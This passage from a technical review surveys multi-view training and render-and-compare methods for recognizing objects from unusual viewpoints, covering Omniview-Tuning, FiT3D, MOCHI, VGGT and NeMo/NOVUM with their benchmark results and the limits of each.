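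### Omniview-Tuning

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied multi-view training to contrastive image-text models in *Omniview-Tuning*. Their earlier method, VIAT, took about 400 GPU hours to train one network on 1,000 objects, which made it impractical for larger models and datasets.

The researchers first built MVCap, a data set of 4.6 million image-text pairs covering about 95,000 objects in 1,600 categories. Roughly half the images are renderings of 24,495 3D models, each from 100 random viewpoints. Most of the rest are frames from MVImgNet's walk-around videos. A vision-language model wrote the captions. Because it sometimes called a couch a bed when the view changed, the researchers included the correct category in each prompt.

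Training combines the usual image-text loss with a second loss that pulls the features of an object's views together. An object with 100 views has 4,950 possible pairs, so comparing them all would be slow. Before each pass through the data, a program instead calculates a weighted average of the features of each object's views. Views with close neighbours get more weight, which keeps isolated views from shifting the average much. Training then moves only the five views farthest from the average towards it. This is meant to save time and avoid excessive alignment.

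The method also limited how much of the model could change. The text encoder stayed fixed, and the image encoder changed only through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a large matrix of existing weights. For a matrix of 768 by 768 numbers, about 590,000 in total, the two thin matrices would have about 12,000 numbers between them. A small added module then adjusts the image features, and its output makes up a tenth of the final result. In the largest model, training changed 11.8 million of 428 million parameters.

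The table shows top-1 accuracy before and after tuning for three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The first four tests are difficult mainly because of viewpoint. MIRO is presumably the set of photographs that Kanezaki and colleagues made for RotationNet, with 120 objects seen from all around, including below.

| Test | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V, renderings | 54.4 → 61.9 | 58.1 → 65.4 | 65.7 → 72.2 |
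| ImageNet-V+, renderings | 37.1 → 59.5 | 44.2 → 61.7 | 53.2 → 69.8 |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 46.9 → 52.8 | 48.5 → 56.9 | 52.4 → 57.3 |
| MIRO, photographs | 33.0 → 35.4 | 34.6 → 42.4 | 42.3 → 50.0 |
| Average of these four | 42.8 → 52.4 | 46.4 → 56.6 | 53.4 → 62.3 |
| Average of five other shifts, such as sketches | 52.2 → 49.7 | 53.6 → 52.9 | 56.8 → 57.3 |

Ruan and colleagues report average gains of 8.9 to 10.2 points on the viewpoint tests and average losses of 0.2 to 2.6 points on the other shifts. Their detailed results imply slightly smaller losses, and a small gain for the largest model. Some changes on individual tests were larger than these averages, with the smallest model losing about 11 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet's categories and gaining 8 on another test.

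ImageNet-V+ accounts for about half of the total gain on the viewpoint tests. Without it, the average gains are between 5 and 8 points. It may also be an unusually favourable test, because MVCap includes objects from VIAT's training collection, which probably overlaps with ImageNet-V+.

A stronger starting model improved less. The largest version of MetaCLIP, which scored 62.7 per cent on the viewpoint tests before tuning, gained only 1.8 points on average. Its accuracy rose on both sets of renderings but fell by almost 2 points on both OOD-CV and MIRO. Results were similarly split when the researchers put a tuned CLIP encoder into LLaVA-7B, a vision-language model. The share of captions that named the correct category rose from 20.4 to 26.4 per cent on ImageNet-V+ but stayed at about 46 per cent on OOD-CV's unusual poses.

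Two further experiments measured how much parts of the method contributed. In the largest OpenCLIP model, training on MVCap with the image-text loss alone raised the viewpoint average by 2.6 points. Adding the small module increased the gain to 4.1 points, and also pulling the views together increased it to 8.9, as one might expect if shared captions align views only weakly. Choosing outlying views mattered less, scoring about 1 point higher than choosing views at random in the smallest model.

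None of this shows that the tuned models recognize inverted objects. The virtual cameras for MVCap's renderings were all in the upper hemisphere, and the objects in walk-around videos rest on their usual supports. MIRO includes views from below, but Ruan and colleagues report only the average accuracy over its images. To test this, they would need to report accuracy separately for undersides and upside-down poses.

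### Fine-tuning features through a 3D scene

The methods so far mostly align one list of features per picture. Models such as DINOv2 also produce a list for each small patch, and a robot could use these patch features to find a mug's handle in two photographs. Researchers have tried to make patch features consistent across views by linking them to points in a 3D scene.

*Improving 2D Feature Representations by 3D-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2024) introduced FiT3D. FiT3D first represents a room as many small, translucent blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. Each blob also stores 64 numbers that describe the features of its part of the room. FiT3D adjusts these numbers until the blobs, drawn from each camera position, reproduce DINOv2's features for the photograph taken there. Because each blob has to fit many photographs, its features become a compromise between the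 views. FiT3D then trains DINOv2 to produce these shared features from a single photograph.

The researchers used 230 indoor scenes, and the second stage took 8.5 hours on one graphics processor. Adding the tuned features to the originals made estimating depth and labelling image regions more accurate. On ADE20k, a varied set of scenes outside the training data, the overlap between predicted and correct regions rose from 44.3 to 45.9 per cent. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs barely changed, from 80.02 to 80.00 per cent. The researchers expected this, because classification relies mainly on a summary of the whole picture, which FiT3D doesn't aim to improve.

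*Multiview Equivariance Improves 3D Correspondence Understanding with Minimal Feature Finetuning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents MEF, a training method that doesn't use 3D reconstruction. MEF renders two views of an object and, for a point in the first view, trains the network to rank the matching point in the second view above other points. For DINOv2, this raised by 9.6 percentage points the share of objects whose pose a program estimated to within 3 centimetres and 3 degrees.

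Training on a single object produced much of the benefit, even when the object was a plain hemisphere. Training for one step on one pair of views improved pose estimation by 4.9 points. A network can't learn what the back of a kettle looks like from a hemisphere, so the training probably made information already in DINOv2's features easier to use for matching.

### What alignment can erase

*DDMS* (Kwak, Kagami and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on two tests and found a clear case of lost detail. In the first test, a program had to find the same point of a room in another photograph. In the second, it had to find the same part on a different object of the same category, such as the left ear of another cat. The table shows the percentage of points matched within a small distance of the right place. It also includes *Splat and Distill* (2026), a successor to FiT3D that uses a network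 to build the 3D scene directly instead of fitting each scene separately.

| Features | Same point in a room | Same part on another object |
|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 21.7 | 53.0 |
| FiT3D | 22.9 | 30.3 |
| MEF | 39.2 | 56.8 |
| Splat and Distill | 28.7 | 53.7 |
| DDMS | 66.0 | 61.5 |

FiT3D made matching slightly better within a room but much worse between objects. Kwak and colleagues explain that averaging features across views can smooth out the fine differences needed to tell neighbouring parts apart. The original features may still contain this detail, which would help explain why FiT3D works best when its features are combined with the original ones.

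DDMS adds two safeguards. It ranks points close together in 3D above points far apart, even if the distant ones look similar. It also penalizes features that move too far from DINOv2's originals. During training, it combines DINOv2 with a model that predicts camera positions and depth from several images, then trains a second network to reproduce the combined features from one image. These results show that multi-view training doesn't have to erase detail, but they measure how well the features match points across images rather than how well they identify objects.

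*Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) points out another limitation of FiT3D and MEF. After training, both process each photograph separately, so they can't use a second photograph to resolve an ambiguity in the first. The paper's method processes several views together. This could help a robot that can move its camera, but not a program that has only one picture.

### Whether the gains reach new categories

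After training on many views of other mugs, recognizing a new mug is easier than recognizing an object from a category that had no multi-view training. Sanyal and colleagues provide some evidence on the harder case. They trained new classifiers on the features learned from Toybox and tested them on other data sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, pairing frames from the same video raised accuracy from 26.7 to 34.4 per cent. On ALOI, where the task is to identify individual objects, accuracy rose from 79.9 to 95.1 per cent.

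The features were therefore useful beyond the 12 training categories. But the new classifiers learned from labelled examples of the new categories, and CIFAR-100 contains mostly ordinary web photographs. The gain on CIFAR-100 doesn't show that a network will recognize a new category in a pose missing from its labelled examples.

Omniview-Tuning doesn't settle this question either. Ruan and colleagues mixed ImageNet's training photographs with MVCap, so their ImageNet-based tests don't contain new categories. On CIFAR-100, which was not in the tuning data, accuracy after tuning fell from 75.8 to 65.0 per cent for the smallest OpenCLIP model and from 83.7 to 79.2 per cent for the largest.

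*Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026) addresses new objects more directly. It trains a network on renderings of 6,000 3D models and reserves 100 other objects for the classification task. The two images in each positive pair differ by a 30-degree change of viewpoint and a random in-plane rotation. A factory could use such a network to sort newly designed parts without retraining it. This task is closer to matching a particular shape than to naming a mug, because two parts with similar uses may need different labels.

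When Ibrahim and colleagues varied the pose of only some training categories, the benefit didn't extend to the other categories. Repeating the experiment with a contrastive loss that directly links views of the same object would test whether this changes the result.

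## Matching unfamiliar objects across viewpoints

People can tell that two photographs show the same machine part without knowing what the part is called. Researchers test this ability separately from naming by using objects that have no names or that all share the same name.

### The odd-one-out task

In an odd-one-out trial, two pictures show object A from different viewpoints and a third shows object B, which the observer has to pick out. If A and B are similar chairs, recognizing the category doesn't help because all three pictures show chairs. If they are invented shapes, the observer has no names for them. Comparing outlines can also mislead, since a chair seen from the front may look more like another chair from the front than like itself from behind. Researchers can make the task harder by choosing more similar objects or viewpoints that are further apart.

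Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, built a benchmark for this task called MOCHI. It has more than 2,000 sets of three images, and over 500 people completed about 35,000 trials. The images came from four sources:

- colour photographs of real objects and of invented figures called greebles, in pairs that were either very similar or clearly different
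- grey renderings of animals, chairs, planes and faces on unrelated backgrounds
- renderings of everyday objects without surface textures, where A and B always belonged to the same category
- abstract shapes generated by a program.

No object appeared in more than one of a person's main trials, to avoid practice effects.

Some participants did a variant in which they saw A and chose its match from two pictures. Guessing gets half of those trials right but only a third of the odd-one-out trials, so the researchers put both on one scale:

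normalized accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Normalized accuracy is zero for guessing and 100 per cent for no errors. A score of 78 per cent on the odd-one-out task corresponds to picking the right image 85 per cent of the time.

### The human lead in 2024

People averaged 78 per cent on this scale. The best network, DINOv2-Giant, reached 44 per cent, and three sizes of CLIP scored between 23 and 33 per cent. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, performed at chance. Larger networks did better within the DINOv2 and CLIP families, but DINOv2-Giant scored only about 11 points higher than DINOv2-Base despite having thirteen times as many parameters.

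Bonnen and colleagues gave the networks some help that people did not have. They trained a small classifier on the differences between two pictures' features to judge whether both showed the same object. Its training examples came from other trials with the same kind of object. This worked better than measuring the distance between features directly, but people still did far better.

People's lead over DINOv2 depended on the images. DINOv2 came close to people on the planes and animals, and on photographs of clearly different familiar objects, where colour or texture can be enough to find the match. Its accuracy fell to chance on very similar familiar objects, which people could still tell apart.

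People also spent longer on the trials that DINOv2 tended to get wrong. Eye tracking on the photographs showed that different people looked at much the same parts of an object, but DINOv2's internal attention predicted those parts no better than chance. Bonnen and colleagues cite evidence from Ollikka and colleagues that people lose their advantage over networks when they see the images only briefly. They also cite evidence that people lose it when they have damage to the medial temporal lobe, a region that helps combine information from successive glances. The advantage may therefore come partly from comparing the objects part by part, which a network can't do if it processes each picture separately.

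### How VGGT picks the odd object

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested multi-view models, which process several pictures together, on the MOCHI task. VGGT did best. During training, it receives photographs of one scene taken from different places and learns to predict where each camera was and how far away the surface at each pixel is. A version of DINOv2-Large first turns each photograph into patch features. Later layers alternate between combining information within each photograph and across all of them, as Han, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*.

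VGGT also outputs a confidence value for each pixel's depth. Leaving out a term for depth differences between neighbouring pixels, the training loss for one pixel is

loss = c × e − α log c

where e is the error in the predicted depth, c is the confidence and α is a constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, while the second term penalizes low confidence. For a given error, the loss is smallest when c = α/e. If α is 0.2, the best confidence is 2 for an error of 0.1 and 0.5 for an error of 0.4. Training therefore pushes confidence up where VGGT's depth estimates are usually accurate.

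VGGT is not trained to judge whether two pictures show the same object. But a second view of an object helps it work out the object's depth, and a view of a different object should help less. The researchers therefore gave VGGT the three possible pairs of pictures one at a time and averaged the confidence for each pair. They chose the picture whose two pairs had the lowest average confidence as the odd one out. For example, if the two views of A give a confidence of 8 together, and 5 and 6 when paired with B (invented numbers), the averages are 6.5 and 7 for the views of A and 5.5 for B, so B is the odd one out. This method needs no further training.

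VGGT had a normalized accuracy of 83.0 per cent, compared with 78.9 for people and 28.5 for DINOv2-Large. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant over the 21 test conditions. The reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for VGGT from about 1 point worse than people to 9 points better. The result held for both everyday objects and abstract shapes, which VGGT is unlikely to have encountered in its training scenes.

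The study concludes that multi-view learning is sufficient for human-level perception of three-dimensional shape, but the three other multi-view models it tested, DUSt3R, MASt3R and π³, did not reach human accuracy. Something else about VGGT, such as its design or training data, must also matter.

### Links to human errors and response times

Trials that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for VGGT too. For each trial, the researchers calculated how much higher VGGT's confidence was for the pair it treated as matching than for the other two pairs, then sorted the trials by this margin into 30 groups. People were right 63.0 per cent of the time in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5 per cent in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between margin and human accuracy was 0.83.

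The second comparison used VGGT's 24 later layers. For each trial, the researchers found the earliest layer at which the features identified the odd object and kept doing so in every later layer. People took about 3.2 seconds on the trials that VGGT solved earliest and up to 4.2 seconds on those it solved later, roughly 31 milliseconds more per layer. The correlation, again between group averages, was 0.80.

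Averaging removes most of the variation between individual trials, so these correlations make the links look stronger than they are. After the researchers controlled for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between solution layer and response time was 0.159, which corresponds to about 2.5 per cent of the variation. Trials that are hard for people can also be hard for a model that is much less accurate. In the 2024 study, DINOv2 scored far lower than people, but its accuracy had a correlation of 0.35 with theirs across individual trials.

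The researchers acknowledge that the link with response time may reflect how hard the trials are rather than a method that people and VGGT share. VGGT processes both pictures in a single pass, whereas people move their eyes between them.

### Why the comparison with DINOv2 is uneven

The program obtained answers from VGGT and DINOv2-Large in different ways, so the gap of more than 50 points between them is not due only to the quality of their features.

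| Observer | How it processed the pictures | How researchers obtained the answer | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2026 analysis | Together | Direct choice | 78.9% |
| VGGT | In pairs | Confidence, no extra training | 83.0% |
| DINOv2-Large, 2026 | Separately | Similarity of features, no extra training | 28.5% |
| DINOv2-Large, 2024 | Separately | Trained same-or-different classifier | 40% |
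| DINOv2-Giant, 2024 | Separately | Trained same-or-different classifier | 44% |

The two scores for DINOv2-Large suggest that changing the readout alone can change the score by about 12 points, although the studies may have averaged the conditions differently. The study describes the DINOv2 encoder inside VGGT as frozen. If so, all of VGGT's information about a picture comes through DINOv2's patch features, which must already contain the details needed to match the objects. VGGT adds a way to compare patches between pictures. In its middle layers, for example, attention from a point on a chair in one view went to the same part of the chair in the other view, though the researchers chose these points by hand.

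A fairer test would compare the two pictures in the same way for both sets of features. One could train a small network to compare DINOv2's patches across the pictures, using same-or-different labels but no depth or camera positions. If it performed as well as VGGT, the joint comparison would explain most of the gap. If it performed worse, learning about depth and camera position would explain more of it.

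The result also provides little evidence about naming. VGGT has no category names, and each trial presents both views of the object at once. Someone who names an upside-down mug has to compare it with what they remember about mugs, and they may never have seen that particular one. VGGT could in principle help a program match a new picture to a library of labelled photographs, but the odd-one-out task doesn't test this.

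### Unrelated pictures and noise

VGGT's confidence is useful for comparing pairs of pictures, but its output may not show whether two pictures belong together at all. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) tested VGGT and three similar models on pictures from unrelated scenes, repeated copies of one picture, and random noise. The models often produced dense three-dimensional shapes anyway.

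The researchers also tested scores that use such models to judge whether a set of pictures shows one scene. A basic score built on VGGT correctly rated random mixtures of scenes as less consistent than real scenes at all seven set sizes. When only one picture came from another scene, it rated the set as less consistent at four of the seven sizes. It rated pure noise as more consistent than real scenes every time. These scores compare image features at the points that VGGT matches, so they don't directly measure its confidence, but the results do show that a plausible reconstruction is poor evidence of a real match.

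VGGT's last layer contains better information about whether photographs show the same scene. Han and colleagues mixed photographs of one scene with photographs of others, then discarded those whose last-layer features were too different from a chosen photograph's. With one fixed threshold, this removed between 59 and 98 per cent of the unrelated photographs, depending on the data set. Features from DINOv3, which processes each photograph separately, removed between 0 and 26 per cent. A stricter threshold could remove more photographs but also discard useful ones, so it matters that the filtering also improved VGGT's estimates of camera position. On one data set with many unrelated photographs, it reduced the error in camera rotation by more than three-quarters. Rejecting photographs of unrelated scenes is still much easier than telling two similar chairs apart.

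### Same shape or mirror image

Another test of shape matching is to tell a rotated object from its mirror image, as Shepard and Metzler's participants did. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, gave this task to a classifier trained on category labels and to CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They used seven data sets of 20,000 pairs each, showing block figures made of five to nine cubes, rotated text, or pieces of fruit on a table. They trained a small network on the features from each layer of each model to decide whether the second picture was a rotated or a mirrored version of the first.

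When the camera moved around a block figure at a constant height, every network could do the task to some extent. When the camera's height also varied, only the largest DINOv3 model succeeded, and only around layer 18. The fruit scenes were easiest from directly above, where moving the camera around only rotates the image in-plane, and became harder at lower angles as the pieces of fruit hid more of one another. MAE failed at every layer, which is consistent with its chance-level score on MOCHI.

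Mason and colleagues argue that the task requires information about pose, although features that ignored rotation but distinguished left-handed from right-handed shapes would also be enough. They did find pose information in the better layers. As a block figure turned through a full circle, its features traced a smooth ring in layer 16 of the largest DINO models, but not in layer 3.

Middle layers usually did better than final ones. Bonnen and colleagues used features from the end of each network, so the MOCHI scores may underestimate what the networks contain. But in the mirror-image test, each small network also had thousands of labelled pairs to learn from, while VGGT had no training on the odd-one-out task.

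### Finding corresponding parts from another viewpoint

Matching whole objects is easier if an observer can find the same part in both pictures. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* tested a related ability in neural networks, using walk-around videos from 15 categories. A program stored each network's features for image patches from some viewpoints, with each patch labelled by category or as background. For each patch in a new view, it found the 30 most similar stored patches and used their labels. The networks had no further training.

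The easiest setting used stored views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees and test views between them. The hardest used a single stored view at 0 degrees and test views up to 90 degrees. The table shows the overlap between predicted and correct regions, where 1 is perfect overlap.

| Network | Easiest | Hardest | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
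| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

DINOv2's performance dropped little on this task, even though DINOv2-Large did badly on MOCHI. In this task, a patch of one sofa can get the right label by matching any part of any sofa, whereas MOCHI often requires telling apart two objects of the same category. DINOv2's features can therefore be stable enough to find a sofa from a new angle without making it easy to tell which sofa it is.

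### Sideways photographs

Multi-view models learn from photographs taken from many places, but most of those photographs are probably upright. *Which Way Is Up?* (Shi and Gong, 2026) tested what happens when some photographs are not upright. This is a practical problem because many phones store portrait photographs sideways with a tag recording how to rotate them, and the standard software for four of the five models tested ignores this tag.

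Each model estimated the cameras' relative positions from sets of 12 photographs. The score for each pair of cameras is the fraction of thresholds from 0 to 30 degrees at which the errors in rotation and direction are both below the threshold. For example, a pair whose larger error is 6 degrees scores 0.8. The table shows the average score with all photographs upright and how far it fell when three of the 12 were turned sideways.

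| Model | All upright | Loss with three sideways |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω, a successor to VGGT | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| VGGT | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| π³ | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| MapAnything | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

The researchers corrected for the turn before scoring the camera positions, so the losses show that the models depend on which way up a scene appears. VGGT was among the least affected. But the test measured camera positions in whole scenes, so it doesn't show how well VGGT would match a sideways object in MOCHI.

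Low confidence was a weak sign that a photograph was sideways in the two models whose performance fell the most. Depth Anything 3 gave a sideways photograph lower confidence than an upright one from the same set in 70 per cent of comparisons, and MapAnything did so in 62 per cent. Chance would be 50 per cent.

Turning the photographs upright first helps, but a program has to detect which ones are rotated. Two orientation classifiers corrected at least 95 per cent of the rotated photographs, but they also turned 3 to 5 per cent of the upright ones. A program that estimates the direction of gravity turned none of the upright photographs and corrected 97 per cent of those that Shi and Gong had turned sideways, but only 15 per cent of the upside-down ones.

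## Recognition by fitting a three-dimensional model to the image

VGGT compares photographs with each other, so it can't name a mug from a single picture. A program that stores a three-dimensional model of each category can compare the picture with those models instead. It can turn its mug model until the model looks as much like the picture as possible, do the same with its kettle model, and choose the one that fits better. Researchers call this analysis by synthesis, or render-and-compare.

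### Searching over category and pose

Let F be the image, or features computed from it, y a category and m a pose. The program looks for the pair (y, m) that maximizes

log p(F | y, m) + log p(y, m)

The first term measures how well an object of category y in pose m accounts for the image. The second measures how common that combination is. If the program treats all combinations as equally common, it can drop the second term, and it then doesn't penalize an upside-down mug for its unusual pose.

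In pose estimation, the program receives the category y and searches only over m. In classification, it has to search over both y and m, although it outputs only y.

Suppose the picture shows an upside-down mug. The table gives invented similarities between the picture and what each model would show at three places.

| Category and pose | Top | Side | Bottom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, upright | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
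| Mug, upside down | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Kettle, upright | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Kettle, upside down | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The upside-down mug has the highest total, so the program answers "mug". If it had considered only upright poses, it would have answered "kettle". It would make the same mistake if its search for the mug's pose got stuck near upright.

### Why features are easier to fit than pixels

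To reproduce a photograph pixel by pixel, a program needs the right colours, lighting and detailed shape. A model of a red saloon car fits a photograph of a blue hatchback badly even in the correct pose. The mismatch between model and photograph can also rise and fall many times as the model turns, so a program that adjusts the pose in small steps may stop at the wrong pose.

Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021) compared features instead in *NeMo*. They trained a network to produce similar features for the same part of different cars, such as the front left wheel, whatever the colour or exact shape. The error then changes more smoothly with the pose, and the three-dimensional model can be crude. In most of their tests, they used a plain box in place of the detailed shape.

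### NeMo step by step

NeMo estimates an object's pose when its category, centre and size are already known. It has a separate network for each category.

1. The model is a mesh, a surface made of connected points called vertices. The box versions have about 1,100 vertices, and each vertex stores a list of features.
2. During training, a pose label tells the program where each visible vertex falls in the photograph. Training brings the vertex's stored features close to the image features at that place. It also pushes the features of different parts away from each other and from the background.
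3. For a new photograph, the network extracts a map of features. The program draws the mesh's stored features in 144 starting poses and keeps the pose that fits best.
4. It then adjusts that pose in small steps to reduce the remaining error.

With equal variances, maximizing the likelihood means minimizing

error(m) = Σ ‖fᵢ − θᵢ(m)‖² + Σ ‖fⱼ − β‖²

The first sum covers the places i where the mesh appears in pose m, and the second covers the rest of the image. The image features are fᵢ and fⱼ, θᵢ(m) is the feature the mesh predicts at place i, and β is a typical background feature.

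If a tree hides a car's wheel, the model in the correct pose has a wheel where the image shows leaves. NeMo can then count that place as background. For example, if the squared distance from the image feature there is 1.8 to the wheel feature and 0.4 to the background feature, the hidden wheel adds 0.4 to the error instead of 1.8.

### Pose estimates for hidden objects and new views

The tests used PASCAL3D+ and a version of it with other objects pasted over 20 to 80 per cent of each object. All methods had the same training data. On unobstructed objects, NeMo was within 30 degrees of the correct pose 86.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than StarMap, a network that locates an object's key points, at 89.4 per cent. With 40 to 60 per cent of the object hidden, NeMo scored 65.2 per cent, the better of two ResNet50 networks 58.4 per cent and StarMap 47.2 per cent.

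Wang and colleagues also trained the methods only on front and rear views and tested them on side views. The table shows the percentage of cars with a pose error below each limit.

| Method | Trained views, 30° | New views, 30° | Trained views, 10° | New views, 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, one network for all categories | 97.2 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 11.5 |
| StarMap | 98.2 | 77.6 | 93.7 | 34.2 |
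| NeMo, one box for all cars | 98.0 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 78.8 |
| NeMo, one box per type of car | 96.8 | 97.0 | 94.8 | 85.4 |

NeMo generalizes well here because it can rotate a box to any angle, including angles missing from training. But it can't learn useful features for a vertex that is never visible in training, so the front and rear views presumably included oblique ones that showed part of the side. A box also fits cars unusually well. On the ordinary test, NeMo estimated the pose to within 10 degrees for 95.5 per cent of cars but only 36.4 per cent of boats.

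### From pose to category

The most direct way to classify with NeMo is to fit every category's model and choose the one with the lowest error. Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *NOVUM*. It correctly named 88.0 per cent of unobstructed PASCAL3D+ objects, with only 12 categories to choose from, while ordinary networks scored over 99. This is probably because NeMo trains a separate network for each category. Training does not make the car network's wheel features differ from the bus network's, or put the two networks' errors on the same scale.

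NOVUM uses one feature extractor for all categories and trains it to separate their features. Each category has about 1,100 soft blobs on the surface of a box, and each blob k stores a feature list Cₖ. To classify an image, NOVUM gives category y the score

S(y) = Σ max(best fᵢ · Cₖ in category y, best fᵢ · βₙ)

where the sum covers every place i in the image and the βₙ are stored background features. The program compares each place with all of a category's blobs, without checking whether they could be visible together in one pose.

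In the mug example, suppose each place can match only the parts in the table, and no background feature fits better. The mug still scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.6. The kettle now scores 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.8, which is more than it gets in either pose, because its top matches best upside down and its bottom matches best upright. Ignoring the arrangement makes wrong categories score somewhat higher, but it removes the search over poses. NOVUM therefore uses analysis by synthesis only after it has classified the object, when it draws the model of the chosen category to find the pose. Structural accounts of human vision also rely on parts, but they include the relations between them.

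NOVUM is faster and smaller than NeMo. It classifies an image in about 0.02 seconds and takes about 0.21 seconds more to find the pose. NeMo took 0.41 seconds to find the pose in the same comparison, and about 8 seconds in its original tests. NOVUM has 83 million parameters for 12 categories, while the 12 NeMo networks have 996 million in total.

### Classification against ordinary networks

The table shows the percentage of objects that each method named correctly. The last two columns are from OOD-CV, whose test photographs each differ from the training images in one main respect.

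| Method | PASCAL3D+, unobstructed | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden | OOD-CV, new poses | OOD-CV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.3 | 77.8 | 45.2 | 61.2 | 51.4 |
| Swin | 99.4 | 77.5 | 46.2 | 71.4 | 64.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4 | 81.3 | 50.9 | 61.2 | 56.0 |
| ViT | 99.3 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| NeMo, lowest error | 88.0 | 49.3 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| NOVUM | 99.5 | 88.3 | 59.2 | 88.1 | 85.2 |

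NOVUM's lead on OOD-CV is probably smaller than it looks. Jesslen and colleagues report that ResNet50 scored 55 per cent for new shapes, 45 for unusual surroundings and 47 for bad weather. In the benchmark's original tests, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, reported 73, 79 and 69. Against these higher figures, NOVUM's lead on the three tests would be 7 to 14 points instead of 28 to 40.

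The two studies may have split the images differently, and they also trained their networks differently. Zhao and colleagues cropped each picture to the object and trained ResNet50 as a classifier. The ordinary networks in the NOVUM comparison had to predict pose as well as category. Madan and colleagues found that sharing layers between these two tasks lowers accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of category and viewpoint.

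A later comparison also weakens the case for these 3D models. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025) simplified NOVUM by grouping each category's features into a few "concepts" that people can inspect. The resulting model, CAVE, scored 81.4 per cent on OOD-CV. A model with no 3D representation, which classifies images using concepts suggested by a language model, scored 83.6 per cent. Eight other methods without 3D models scored between 63 and 76 per cent. CAVE had a clear lead on objects that were 40 to 60 per cent hidden, scoring 86.6 per cent against 68.7 for the model that beat it on OOD-CV. The evidence for these 3D models is stronger for hidden objects than for the other changes that OOD-CV tests.

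### Naming an object without finding its pose

On OOD-CV's new poses, NOVUM correctly identified 88.1 per cent of the objects but estimated the pose to within 30 degrees for only 24.8 per cent. NeMo reached that pose accuracy for 35.3 per cent, and the four ordinary networks for between 34.0 and 43.4 per cent. NeMo had succeeded with cars, but that test changed only the horizontal viewing angle, and cars are unusually box-shaped.

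It also shows that NOVUM can name an object without estimating how it has been rotated. NOVUM must still be able to identify enough of the object's parts from its features in the new pose.

Jesslen and colleagues argue that the 3D shape still matters in training. When they gave each category a single feature list instead of one per blob, accuracy on the most heavily hidden objects fell from 59.2 to 44.0 per cent. But replacing the box with a sphere barely lowered accuracy, to 59.0 per cent. The benefit may therefore come mainly from having many distinct part features rather than from their 3D arrangement. A network with as many features per category but no 3D arrangement would test this.

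### Where the fitting fails

A search that starts too far from the right pose can settle on a wrong one. NeMo estimated the pose to within 30 degrees for 86.7 per cent of images with 144 starting poses, 80.4 per cent with six and 54.9 per cent with one. Objects that could be in any orientation would probably need more starting poses than upright ones, since covering every orientation to within 30 degrees takes more than 133 poses.

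Some failures are unrelated to the search. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of methods for factories, notes that several poses of a symmetric object can fit equally well, which hurts pose estimation but needn't affect naming. Transparent and reflective surfaces make both harder because their appearance is a poor guide to their shape. The review adds that careful fitting can be too slow for a moving production line.

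A fixed box also suits a bus better than a cat, which can curl up or stretch out. NOVUM's shapes can't bend, and its tests used rigid categories. *Common3D* (2025) instead learns deformable models of common objects from casually recorded videos, without labels.

The time needed to label poses is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues spent about 15 minutes per image labeling and checking 2,632 photographs, more than 650 hours in total. At that rate, the 1.2 million images in ImageNet would take about 300,000 hours.

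### Replacing the pose labels

In *DINeMo*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model like NeMo without pose labels. They used features from DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to match places in a photograph with vertices on a template mesh. These matches often confused a car's left and right sides because they look alike. The program therefore estimated the car's overall orientation from all the matches together, then gave less weight to matches with vertices that would be hidden in that orientation.

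The researchers tested DINeMo only on cars, with the category given. Its pose estimate was within 30 degrees of the true pose for 92.8 per cent of unobstructed cars, compared with 95.5 for ResNet50 and 97.9 for NOVUM, both trained with pose labels. With 60 to 80 per cent of the car hidden, DINeMo scored 43.9 per cent, ahead of ResNet50's 36.9 but behind NOVUM's 49.8. Increasing the number of unlabelled photographs from 2,048 to 15,000 raised its accuracy only from 93.1 to 93.7 per cent.

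*Geometry Matters* (2026) obtains the mesh and the pose automatically. Pretrained models outline the object and build a mesh from one photograph, and render-and-compare refines the pose. The program then checks the yaw against a separate estimate of the object's orientation. The results serve as training labels for matching parts between objects.

Other recent work applies analysis by synthesis to related tasks that do not involve naming an object. *PASR* (2026) jointly estimates an object's pose, shape and visible parts to find its 3D model in a collection. *Infer3D* (2026) reconstructs scenes from camera positions unlike those in training.

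### The number of categories

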